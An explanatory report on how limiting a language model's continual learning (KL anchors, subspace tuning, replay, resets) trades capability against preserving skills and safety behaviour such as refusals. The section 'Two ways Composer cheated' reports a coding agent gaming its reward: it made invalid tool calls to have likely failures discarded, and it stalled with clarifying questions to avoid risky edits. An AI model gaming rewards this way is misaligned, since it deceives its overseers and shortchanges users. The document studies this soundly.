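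Anchoring a model on the new task's prompts can still work in the right setting. In CRAFT, a system built by Hossen and colleagues, the model's weights stay frozen and training adjusts small edits to its internal signals. Tasks with similar outputs share an edit, and a forward-KL penalty keeps the shared edit close to its existing behaviour when a new task joins. On a small Llama model, removing the penalty lowered the average score over all tasks from 46.7 to 41.6 and raised average forgetting from 0.5 to 5.4 points. Penalty strength made little difference between 0.1 and 1.0, with average scores staying between 45.9 and 47.9. The penalty probably worked because similar tasks were grouped, so the new task's prompts could stand in for the old ones. When the researchers rescaled the penalty and made it very strong, the model barely learned tasks that joined a shared edit.

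### Restricting the weights instead of the outputs

Chavan and colleagues tested the KL penalty as an alternative to their own method, subspace tuning, which limits changes to the weights directly. A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices, and each matrix can be broken down into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. Subspace tuning finds the strongest 99% of these directions before training, then removes any change along them from every update, which leaves the weakest 1% for new learning. It doesn't limit how far the weights can move in the remaining directions.

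In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B learned science, finance, pathology and general medicine separately. Before training, it averaged 71.0 on the new tasks and 81.0 on the tests of older abilities (this baseline is slightly higher than the one in the KL sweep). After ordinary fine-tuning, the averages were 75.8 and 37.6, and after subspace tuning they were 75.7 and 79.6. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, subspace tuning lowered the new-task average by a tenth of a point and prevented nearly all of the forgetting.

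Some real losses don't show up in the average. In pathology, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 78.3 to 80.4, but the restricted model ended at 77.3, below where it started. In science, the restricted model scored higher than the unrestricted one, 80.1 to 77.6. Chavan and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on another science dataset. There, the weakest 1% of directions were too few to fit the task, so they had to free 10%.

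Updating the set of protected directions loosens the limit. When Chavan and colleagues recomputed the directions from the current weights every ten steps, the new-task average rose to 79.5, but the average for older abilities fell to 74.9. The same trade-off arises when a developer moves an anchor's reference.

The average drop in new-task scores from limiting learning was near zero, but this may be an underestimate because ordinary fine-tuning was not run at its best settings. Chavan and colleagues used one learning rate (the setting for how large each update is) for both methods and say that a fully tuned comparison remains to be done. When they tried three learning rates on FinQA, the highest new-task scores came from ordinary fine-tuning at the lowest rate. A company considering removing the limit would presumably tune these settings properly.

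### Reasoning training without the penalty

Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have often dropped the KL penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025), an influential training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty makes sense when the aim is to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point. The recipe omits the penalty because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from that point.

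Later papers also removed the KL penalty. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), which trained models to reason over long documents, did so to encourage exploration and cited this as common advice. *UloRL* (2025), on very long answers, took the change directly from DAPO. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (May 2026) set the penalty to zero in its main experiments. However, most papers still include some KL penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover later work.

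The gain from removing the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference model during training, is hard to find. With DAPO, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 30% with the standard GRPO method. The paper breaks down this 20-point gain by adding five changes one after another, which contribute 6, 2, 3, 1 and 8 points. Removing the KL penalty isn't one of the five, so its contribution is unknown, and the 20 points shouldn't be cited as the capability lost by keeping the penalty.

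The 2-point gain does come from loosening a limit, although the limit is closer to an update cap. GRPO scores each answer and adjusts the probability of its tokens (words and word fragments). Once a token's probability has risen 20% above its level when the model wrote the answer, the method stops rewarding any further increase. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100% without reaching the limit. The limit holds back rare outputs most, much as reverse KL does. *DAPO* raised the threshold from 20% to 28%, and accuracy went from 36% to 38%. The changes were added in sequence, so the measured gain from this one might have been larger or smaller in a different order.

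A recipe called ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. The survey explains that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated divergence comes to outweigh the reward in the objective. This is evidence that a fixed reference can hinder learning more the longer a model trains, which matters a great deal for a model meant to learn for years. However, replacing the reference gives up a fixed limit on total drift.

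These choices show that many developers consider the penalty an obstacle, at least in mathematics and similar work, but a company might still keep it when updating a released product. The training here happened before release, so the models could still be tested afterwards, and the reference was an unfinished model that nobody had approved for use. DAPO also relied on rewards that a program can check, which leaves a model less room to earn high scores by exploiting a faulty reward than when it learns from users' reactions, where no such check exists.

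### What the output scores miss

All these results are based on a model's outputs, which can be a poor guide to what it has learned or lost. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained small models on sequences of classification tasks, such as sorting a bank's customer messages by what the customer wants. They measured forgetting both in the models' answers and in the internal signals those answers depend on. In one test, they retrained only the output layer, the last part of the network.

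With plain sequential training, final accuracy over all tasks averaged 11%. Retraining only the output layer raised it to 75%, compared with 96% for models trained on all the tasks together, and so recovered three quarters of the apparent loss. For methods that rehearsed old examples or imitated the earlier model, the share recovered this way was 96% to 99%.

This weakens the case for giving up a lot to prevent forgetting, because some of the damage may be easy to repair. The 75% overstates what a working product could do, since Kim and colleagues retrained the output layer for each task before testing it. In a more practical version, they retrained the output layer once per checkpoint, using roughly one stored example per category, and accuracy rose by 23.8 points on average. But even if a developer could later restore the coding assistant's lost refusal, the assistant still wouldn't refuse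 a user who asks for an exploit today.

The same measurements suggest that output scores can also hide how much a limit reduces learning. On the bank messages, Kim and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a widely used method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Measured on the internal signals, LoRA forgot about half as much (1.9 points against 3.7), but learning a new task also improved those signals less than half as much (2.7 points against 6.1). Output accuracy showed severe forgetting for both methods and did not show this trade-off. The models and tasks were small, so the exact ratio may not carry over to a chatbot.

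### From preserving skills to preserving values

None of these experiments measured refusals, honesty or a model's goals. Researchers tuned the limits to preserve scores on mathematics, coding and similar tests, usually balancing this against new learning. A developer who wants a released model's values to stay the same needs a stricter limit, which would probably reduce its capability more.

In the mathematics-and-chat experiments, forward KL prevented 71%, 73% and 45% of the loss on the three models. Suppose that unrestricted learning would lower the coding assistant's refusal rate on doubtful requests from 90% to 50%. An anchor that prevented 73% of that fall would leave the rate at 79%, and one that prevented 45% would leave it at 68%. That may be a good compromise for a skill the company would merely like to keep, but it would fail as a safety limit.

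The bound in CRAFT gives a rough idea of how much tighter a safety limit might have to be. It guarantees that the refusal rate falls by no more than 10 points if a developer holds the divergence on doubtful requests to 0.02 nats. Guaranteeing a fall of no more than 1 point requires a limit of 0.0002 nats, a hundred times smaller. No experiment described here measures how much a model could still learn under that limit, but it would fairly clearly learn less. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* found that CoKL restricted chat learning at ten times its chosen strength, and the very strong version of CRAFT's penalty nearly stopped the model from learning new tasks.

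CoKL, the KL penalty that reduces capability least, would do little to stop a model from refusing less often. Suppose a developer counts a refusal as the right answer to a doubtful request. CoKL would preserve the mix of different kinds of refusal, but it would not penalise a fall in the overall refusal rate. It has a partial safeguard, because when all eight of the learner's sampled answers are wrong, it only pushes the learner towards the saved model's right answers. But at a refusal rate of 70%, all eight answers would comply less than once in ten thousand tries, so a fall from 90% to 70% would meet almost no resistance. The safeguard would act about half the time only once the refusal rate had fallen to around 8%.

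The researchers did test an addition that comes closer to what safety requires, a penalty whenever the learner's overall share of right answers on the mathematics problems fell below the saved model's. With this penalty, chat scores dropped by 8 points on the smallest model, 2 on the middle one and 4 on the largest, and mathematics retention did not consistently improve. The penalty was mild, so a hard limit on the same quantity could well lower chat scores by more.

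It can also be hard to choose prompts that cover the behavior a developer wants to protect. The mathematics anchor had 512 problems from the old task's training data and a program to check answers. A developer can assemble something similar for well-defined refusals, but listing prompts that capture honesty or a model's goals is much harder. Anchoring every prompt would avoid the need for a list, but the anchor would then also cover the new tasks. Chavan and colleagues tested an anchor on new-task answers, and its stronger settings reduced learning without reliably protecting anything.

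Subspace tuning may not avoid this problem, although it needs no list of prompts and reduced performance only slightly on average. It did preserve some behaviour that accuracy scores don't measure. In a separate test on medical questions, ordinary fine-tuning sharply shortened a model's reasoning, while subspace tuning kept it near its original length. But changing only the weakest 1% of directions raised Qwen3-8B's science accuracy from 60.2 to 80.1, which is a large change in behaviour. Changing those directions might also be enough to remove a refusal, especially if users' reactions rewarded its removal.

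A safety limit could reduce capability less than these arguments suggest. Refusals concern a small share of what a coding assistant does, and learning a new library doesn't obviously require the assistant to write exploits. If the two kinds of behaviour share few weights, a developer could hold the refusals almost fixed with little loss in ordinary programming. The forward-KL results give some reason for optimism, since chat learning lost almost nothing on the two larger models. The loss would be greatest where the new skill and the protected behaviour overlap, as when the assistant learns to find security holes so that it can repair them.

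## When unlimited learning costs more than a limit

An unlimited learner can end up less capable than the earlier calculations assumed. Long training can leave a network barely able to learn anything new, and fast learning can ruin old skills, so a limited model is sometimes more capable.

### Networks that stop learning

Plasticity loss is different from forgetting. A coding assistant that forgets can no longer write the code it wrote well last year, while one that has lost plasticity may still write that code but learns a new library slowly or not at all.

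*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Nature, 2024) is a broad demonstration that networks can learn less well as training continues. The researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores meant the network was learning less well. Networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they scored close to a simple linear model, or below it, at every step size the researchers tried.

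The researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk by reinforcement learning. With the friction of the ground held constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Long training caused this collapse even though the task never changed.

The damage from continual training can take a long time to appear, so a short comparison can miss it. In another test, Dohare and colleagues taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same images, but it fell behind after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

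*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that only encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it.

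The two smallest models learned Vietnamese less well from the second cycle on. The 83-million-weight model began to decline only after the seventh cycle, or about 280 billion tokens. Larger models took longer to decline, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of weights. The changes were also small. The largest model's score on the Vietnamese test improved by a little over 1.5% before it began to worsen. All these models are tiny compared with a commercial chatbot, so it is hard to say whether a real product would begin to decline within a year, or within its lifetime.

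### Pulling the weights back

Some limits on the weights preserve plasticity. Dohare and colleagues added L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights that pulls every weight towards zero. With it, the image network kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Their own method, continual backpropagation, also worked. It keeps resetting a tiny share of the network's least-used units to random values. But in the walking task, L2 regularization kept the weights so small that the robot could not settle into a good way of walking.

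Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, changed the target of the pull from zero to the network's own starting weights. Training then minimises

loss + λ × (distance from the starting weights)²,

where λ sets the strength of the pull. This has the same form as an anchor. The idea is that weights the current task doesn't need will drift back to where they began, ready for the next task. On five series of image tasks, this method kept plasticity more consistently than the alternatives. Pulling towards a fresh set of random weights at every step worked much worse, so returning to one fixed point seems to matter.

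The result doesn't carry over directly to a vetted checkpoint. Kumar and colleagues pulled their networks towards random, untrained weights, from which networks learn easily. A vetted checkpoint has already been trained extensively and may have lost some plasticity before release. An anchor might prevent further loss, but there is little reason to expect it to restore plasticity already lost. The networks were also small, and the study did not address forgetting. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained all their language models with weight decay, a standard method that pulls weights towards zero, and still found plasticity loss.

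### Putting some of the lessons in text

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, kept the weights closer to their starting values by giving the model somewhere else to store what it learned. In their method, Fast-Slow Training, the model learns through slow changes to its weights and fast changes to the written instructions that come before each problem. Reinforcement learning trains the weights, and a program called GEPA improves the instructions. The model attempts some problems, then a second language model reads the attempts and errors and proposes an edit to the instructions to prevent those errors. GEPA keeps four or eight versions of the instructions, because different ones work best on different problems. A round of rewriting comes before every six updates to the weights.

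The researchers tested Fast-Slow Training mainly on Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights. In one task, CodeIO, the model predicts the output of a Python function, and in another, HoVer-hard, it writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. A third task consists of mathematics problems. Fast-Slow Training matched the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third of the steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics. Curves fitted to the scores also levelled off higher, at 47.4% against 43.0% on CodeIO and 25.0% against 17.3% on HoVer-hard. Each step took about twice as long on CodeIO, so the time saved there was closer to a third than two thirds.

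At the same reward, the weights had moved up to 70% less from the original model, measured in reverse KL. The product as a whole may have changed more than that suggests, because much of the skill was in the instructions. On CodeIO, the trained weights scored 43.1% with their instructions and 25.1% without them, while the weights from ordinary reinforcement learning scored 38.1% without instructions. A developer who anchored only the weights would miss any change in behaviour that came from the instructions, although a person could read those instructions. On CodeIO, they grew into a long checklist of past mistakes, with repeated warnings against making up numbers.

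Tiwari and colleagues then tested plasticity directly. They trained one model on mathematics by ordinary reinforcement learning and another by Fast-Slow Training, and gave both the same further training on HoVer-hard. The first model's accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. The second learned almost as well as a model with no mathematics training. When the models were trained on physics first, the gap was much smaller, with 19.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 24.2% for Fast-Slow Training.

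The collapse may have happened because the mathematics training removed the few successes the model had on HoVer-hard. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to learn from, and the untrained model solved only 2.6% of these problems. The mathematics training perhaps made the model worse at following unfamiliar instructions, while training under several sets of instructions could have protected the other model. This explanation is a guess, but drift probably wasn't the cause, because mathematics was the only task on which the two methods moved equally far from the original model, as measured by KL, at the same reward.

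### A stream of three tasks

In a test closer to continual learning, one model trained on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in turn, for 200 steps each. During the CodeIO stage, ordinary reinforcement learning started at 18.5% and peaked at 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training finished at 39.8%. The comparison may overstate the loss of plasticity, because 200 steps is a short run. In an experiment on CodeIO alone, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 39.65% after 500 steps.

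The appendix adds the most important comparison for limits, which includes a model trained with a KL penalty towards the original model and another trained on batches in which 20% of the problems came from earlier tasks.

| How the model learned | CodeIO accuracy at the end of the stream |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With a KL penalty | 20.2% |
| With old problems mixed in | 19.1% |
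| With instructions rewritten once per task | 34.2% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6% |

The penalty didn't fix the stall or make it noticeably worse. Its strength was only 0.001, and the ceilings calculated earlier are practically 100% at that strength, so the model was close to unlimited. The result is therefore little evidence of how a strong penalty would perform. It does suggest that Fast-Slow Training succeeded because it had a second place to learn, and that low drift was mostly a by-product. Forgetting can't explain the difference either, since every model in the table kept a HoVer score of 44% to 46%.

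Fast-Slow Training's advantage also depends on the tasks. When the order was reversed, ordinary reinforcement learning stalled on CodeIO again but did better on the final HoVer stage, 49.0% to 45.6%. In a stream of six easier puzzles, both methods learned every task, and Fast-Slow Training was ahead by an average of 4.5 points. A company whose updates resembled the easier stream might never see unlimited learning stall.

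### The shortest route to a new skill

Reinforcement learning preserves a model's older abilities fairly well even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from another source, using no KL penalty for either method. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings, and scored it on six tests of older abilities. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had barely lowered the old scores, while fine-tuning had lowered them a lot, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

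The explanation starts from the fact that many different models can solve the same problem. Take the earlier example of a model that solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, by geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever right answers the model already produces. If it ends with the model always right and still using algebra three times as often as geometry, the reverse KL from the original is

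ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats.

Fine-tuning on worked answers that all use geometry would also make the model always right, and would move it ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 nats from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the always-right model closest to the original.

Loosening the limit therefore stops helping at some point. On this problem, a budget of 0.92 nats is enough for perfect accuracy, and a larger budget only permits movement the task doesn't need.

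That extra movement seems to cause forgetting. The forward KL on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. To check that the distance mattered more than the method, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which labels would give the image network perfect accuracy with the least KL. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

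In the image network, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some small movements caused forgetting, and some large ones did not. A cap on weight movement can therefore block harmless learning and still allow forgetting.

In the CRAFT experiments described earlier, distance on a new task's prompts was a poor predictor of damage. The two findings may be compatible, because CRAFT compared different pairs of tasks, whereas the image experiment compared different ways of learning one task. KL on the new task may help in choosing how to teach the coding assistant a library, but be a poor predictor of which library will damage its older skills. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

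### Replay, and the room it needs

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that a model with room to spare needn't give up old skills to gain new ones. Their remedy is replay, which means mixing old material into the new training. Developers often lack the old material, but a language model can write its own. The researchers freeze a copy of the model, let it generate text, and penalise the learning model whenever its predictions on that text differ from the copy's. Training minimises

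loss on the new task + λ × forward KL on the replayed text.

This is an anchor that covers only old material, like the mathematics anchor described earlier.

In the simplest test, a model with 2 million weights learned addition, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then a second kind of addition. Ordinary training erased each earlier skill, but replaying examples the model had generated itself preserved them all. In a larger test, a 205-million-weight model trained on general web text and then on mathematical text. Replay with a KL penalty caused the least forgetting. LoRA, which trains only added weights, taught the model less than ordinary fine-tuning and caused more forgetting, so restricting the model's learning did not by itself protect what it already knew.

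Replay also weakens the case for small updates. Without it, Marek and colleagues could reduce forgetting by lowering the learning rate, but at low rates, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the target. An update cap slows learning in much the same way. With replay, the model could take large steps and reach its target sooner with little forgetting. A developer who uses replay well may therefore be able to loosen the update cap.

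The method fails when the model has no storage capacity left. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, and long training on a lot of text uses up that capacity. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two models of 6 million weights. The one already trained on 20 tokens of text per weight improved its Spanish without losing English, while the one trained on 17,000 lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models never reached the target for Spanish. Developers train some small commercial models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to keep running costs low. These models are likely to lose the most capability from an anchor.

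Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 46 million weights learning a single new task. The exception is a Llama model with a billion weights, which learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and kept almost all of its general knowledge. To produce replay text, the researchers gave it only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote text such as a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python. Replaying such text would give a model little practice at refusing, so a developer using replay as a safety limit would have to add doubtful requests deliberately. Replay also didn't help with the CodeIO stall in the three-task stream, where forgetting wasn't the problem.

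### What happens when facts change

Harrington and colleagues tested putting all the learning into text, an approach that the success of Fast-Slow Training might suggest. They used GEPA on a frozen 8-billion-weight Qwen model, which worked through tool use, questions about company accounts, and then biology. GEPA raised accuracy on the accounts questions by almost 40%, but after the biology stage that score fell nearly to its starting level. Another method, which keeps a running playbook of advice, showed the same pattern.

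This is severe forgetting, even though the weights had not changed. The instructions for biology had replaced or diluted the ones for accounts, and the effect looked worse because answers in the wrong format scored zero. A developer could save the old instructions and restore them, which works if the product can identify which instructions a request needs. That is easier with three separate benchmarks than with the mixed tasks of an office workday.

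The most stable method, a form of anchored learning, trained the weights on each new task while pulling the model's outputs towards those of its previous version. It was the only one of the eight methods to finish with all three scores at or above their starting points. It also did well at predicting from annual reports whether a company's share price would rise, a task with noisy feedback. Its accuracy on later years climbed to about 62%, while the reinforcement-learning method GRPO got worse. But with only 50 test reports per year, 62% is less than two standard errors above chance.

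Harrington and colleagues found that the same anchor failed when facts changed. They tested whether models could learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without damaging facts that had stayed the same. The anchored model didn't learn the new facts, even when the appendix repeated the test with cleaner data and partial credit for near misses. In the first test, its score on unchanged facts also halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15, but this harm disappeared in the repeat. GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, against 0.17 with no training, and didn't damage the unchanged facts.

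GRPO also includes a KL constraint, so this isn't a clean test of an anchor against no anchor. Plain fine-tuning also failed to learn the changed facts, so the anchor can't fully explain the failure. Still, a pull towards old answers is an obvious handicap when those answers have become wrong. A coding assistant with this handicap would keep recommending a function after the library had removed it.

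### The shape of the cost curve

Capability plotted against the tightness of the limit most likely forms a hump with a broad, fairly flat top. No experiment covers the whole curve, but several cover parts of it. The weakest penalties in the language-model experiments changed almost nothing, and forward KL on old prompts did little harm even when it preserved a good deal. Very strong penalties stop the model from learning.

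*ARMOR* (2026) shows that a limit can be too weak or too strong. It takes a model from a long reinforcement learning run, just before further training makes it worse, and continues training with reverse KL penalties of different strengths. Without a penalty, performance declines. At β = 1, the model is stable but stops improving. The reverse KL penalty did not give both stability and improvement. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. A penalty weak enough to allow real improvement doesn't stop the model from losing some of the good answers it could once produce, and a strong one keeps it too close to its starting point.

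Both papers describe a fixed reference, but moving the reference can raise peak performance. The *Theory* paper proves that if a developer keeps resetting the reference to the latest model, and each round of training is accurate enough, the model keeps its range of good answers and still approaches the best possible performance. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses resets in practice, as the ProRL recipe does, and credits the penalty with keeping long runs stable.

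*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with weakening the penalty over time, using models trained on an imperfect, learned reward. It sets the weakening schedule so that, in theory, both methods lead to the same final model. Weakening the penalty worked better than leaving it fixed, but resets worked better still. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the model near outputs that the reward had scored reliably in the previous round. In a released product, each reset would still need a round of testing first.

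The time horizon affects both how much a limit helps capability and how much it hurts. Over a few weeks, with reliable feedback, an unlimited learner has little time to lose plasticity, so a limit helps little and may lower capability by a few points. Over a year or more, the unlimited learner has longer to deteriorate, especially if its reward is noisy. But a fixed anchor also holds capability back more over that time, as facts change and customers want skills the checkpoint never had. The best long-term choice for capability is probably a moderate limit with a reference that is updated over time.

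A made-up example shows how much the length of a comparison can matter. Suppose a limit of this kind lowers the coding assistant's accuracy by a steady 2 points. Without the limit, accuracy holds for six months and then falls by 0.25 points a month. The limited version becomes the more accurate one after month 14, but its average accuracy since the start takes nearly 27 months to overtake the other's. A company that compared the two versions after one quarter would see only the 2-point loss.

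## What slower learning costs in personalisation and freshness

Users of a slow-learning model would notice two losses that accuracy on new tasks doesn't measure. The model may suit them less well, because it has learned less about how they work, and it may be out of date. Most benchmarks use the same questions for every user, so they can't detect poor fit. Their questions also go out of date along with the model, so the coding assistant could keep its score on a set of January programming problems all year while its advice on the library released in March stayed useless. Companies that already update their models quickly have better evidence on both losses.

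### A new coding agent every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, an agent that edits code, reads files and runs commands, on the reactions of its users. Cursor releases a version and records how people respond to it. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and uses them to update all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

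Cursor measured the gains with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest, and they measure the value of learning from users at all. No group of users received the same learning in weekly or monthly releases, so we can't tell from the test how much the speed contributed. As a hypothetical illustration, if the 2.28% gain built up evenly over 30 days, weekly releases would leave users about three and a half days behind on average, reducing the gain by roughly 0.26 percentage points. Monthly releases would reduce it by about 1.1 points.

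Cursor's main argument for speed is that this kind of reinforcement learning improves the current model using reactions to that model's own actions. After an update, the stored reactions belong to the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect valid data, as Jackson and colleagues explained in their earlier post on Tab. The Composer post adds that training on older data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Holding every version for a week of testing would therefore slow the learning too, with one update a week instead of about 33. The loss would be smaller than that ratio suggests, because a week of reactions makes a much larger batch, and Cursor's rewards are noisy enough to need large batches. A cap on how much each update can change the model causes less of this problem than a testing delay, because reactions to the old version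 are still nearly valid if the new one barely differs from it.

The advantage of a five-hour cycle may also shrink. Composer now gets most feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. When feedback takes most of a day to arrive, a day of testing adds proportionately less delay.

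### Two ways Composer cheated

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. In a simplified version, a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, so a task with a 20% chance of success is worth −0.6 on average, while a discarded example is worth 0. An invalid call then gives a higher average reward on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

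The other, subtler flaw was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

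Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but also harder to get away with, because real users complain. That is plausible when the cheating annoys users, but it is much less reassuring when the model stops refusing harmful requests, since users who wanted exploit code would not complain about getting it.

Cursor describes a test before each release but no limit on how far Composer may move from a vetted version. The tests check for significant regressions from one version to the next, so they could miss a slow decline spread over the 144 versions that a five-hour cycle allows in 30 days. A cap on single updates could miss it too. Requiring every new version to match a fixed set of scores from a vetted checkpoint would catch such a decline without slowing the cycle.

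### The earlier suggestion model

Tab's results look larger than Composer's, with 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher accept rate. But together these changes give 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. The gain for users was fewer interruptions. If the old model's accept rate was 30%, programmers would accept 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and dismiss 700. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 303 and dismiss 487.

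A company under a strict limit could freeze the model and let only a separate filter learn, which would presumably keep some of the reduction in unwanted suggestions. Jackson and colleagues describe a separate filter that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used in 2022. A simple statistical model took 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Cursor chose to train Tab itself because the large model already represents the code in far more detail than a filter can. That is a good reason to expect a better result, but Cursor did not publish a comparison of the two approaches.

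### What advertisers lose when a model is stale

Advertising and recommendation systems have the longest commercial record of fast updating. Their models predict whether a person will click on an ad or watch a video, and new ads and videos arrive all day.

In an early measurement at Facebook, *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), He, Pan and colleagues trained a model on one day of data and tested it on each of the following days. Its predictions got worse as the delay grew. They measured error by normalised entropy, which is the model's average prediction error divided by the error from assuming the average click rate for every ad. Retraining daily instead of weekly lowered it by about 1%, nearly a third of the 3.4% reduction from the paper's main modelling idea, feeding the output of decision trees into a simpler model.

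ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, later tested much shorter delays. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) trained a click model on several days of public advertising data, then let it keep learning from the rest. It reported AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Without further learning, AUC was about 79.4%. Copying the updates to the live model every five hours raised it to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78%, and every half hour to 79.80%.

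Updating less often than the fastest setting still gave most of the benefit. Limiting updates to once an hour instead of every half hour would lose 0.02 points, while stopping them altogether would lose about 0.4. The larger loss would matter to an advertising company, though it sounds small, because it would apply across billions of predictions.

Both companies also found that some parts of a model need to be fresher than others. Facebook's researchers suggested retraining the slow-to-build decision trees every day or two and the simpler model on top almost continuously. ByteDance updates the numbers that represent individual users and items within minutes, but copies the shared network weights to the live service only about once a day, because they change more slowly. A developer could divide a model the same way for safety, making small, frequent updates to the parts that hold recent information,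 and updating the parts that every user shares more slowly, with testing.

The loss is probably not the same size for language models. A click model represents a new ad largely through numbers learned from people's reactions, so without updates it has very little information about that ad. A language model can use a new library's documentation as soon as it is in the prompt. Training on new facts also doesn't guarantee that a model learns them, as Harrington and colleagues found with the changed Wikipedia entries. How much staleness harms a frozen language model's performance therefore depends heavily on how well the product finds the right text.

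### Personalising with text or with weights

Widely used products already personalise through text, with the same weights for every user. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes how ChatGPT remembers details about its users and how Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback.

Researchers have compared several versions of this with changes to the weights. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) includes the main ones among its baselines. One version retrieves the most relevant records from a user's history and adds them to the prompt, and another adds a written profile of the user's preferences. The weight-based alternative trains a private LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights described earlier, on each user's data. The adapter can also be combined with a retrieved record or a profile.

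Retrieving a user's text can personalise a model much better than training weights on it. Salemi and Zamani (2024) compared retrieval with private adapters on seven tasks from LaMP, a standard personalisation benchmark that includes tagging films as a particular user would and writing headlines in a particular author's style. On average, retrieval improved on an unpersonalised model by 14.9%, private adapters by 1.1%, and the two together by 16.0%. Adapters worked better for users with more data, which suggests that most people don't leave enough of a record to train millions of weights.

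Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, found a way round that shortage. They first trained private adapters for many users and found that the adapters had much in common. Thirty-two directions of change learned from one group of users accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size. The same number of random directions accounted for less than 1%.

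The LINEUP system learns a bank of small adjustments from a large group of users and then freezes it. For a new user, it picks the adjustments that suit that person's history and reweights them for each request. It trains only eight numbers for each new user, which together steer a further shared correction. A private adapter in the same study had 4.19 million trainable weights per user, about 500,000 times as many. On six LaMP tasks, LINEUP scored best on all 12 measures, ahead of both retrieval and private adapters. Its error in predicting users' ratings was 11.4% lower than the strongest rival's.

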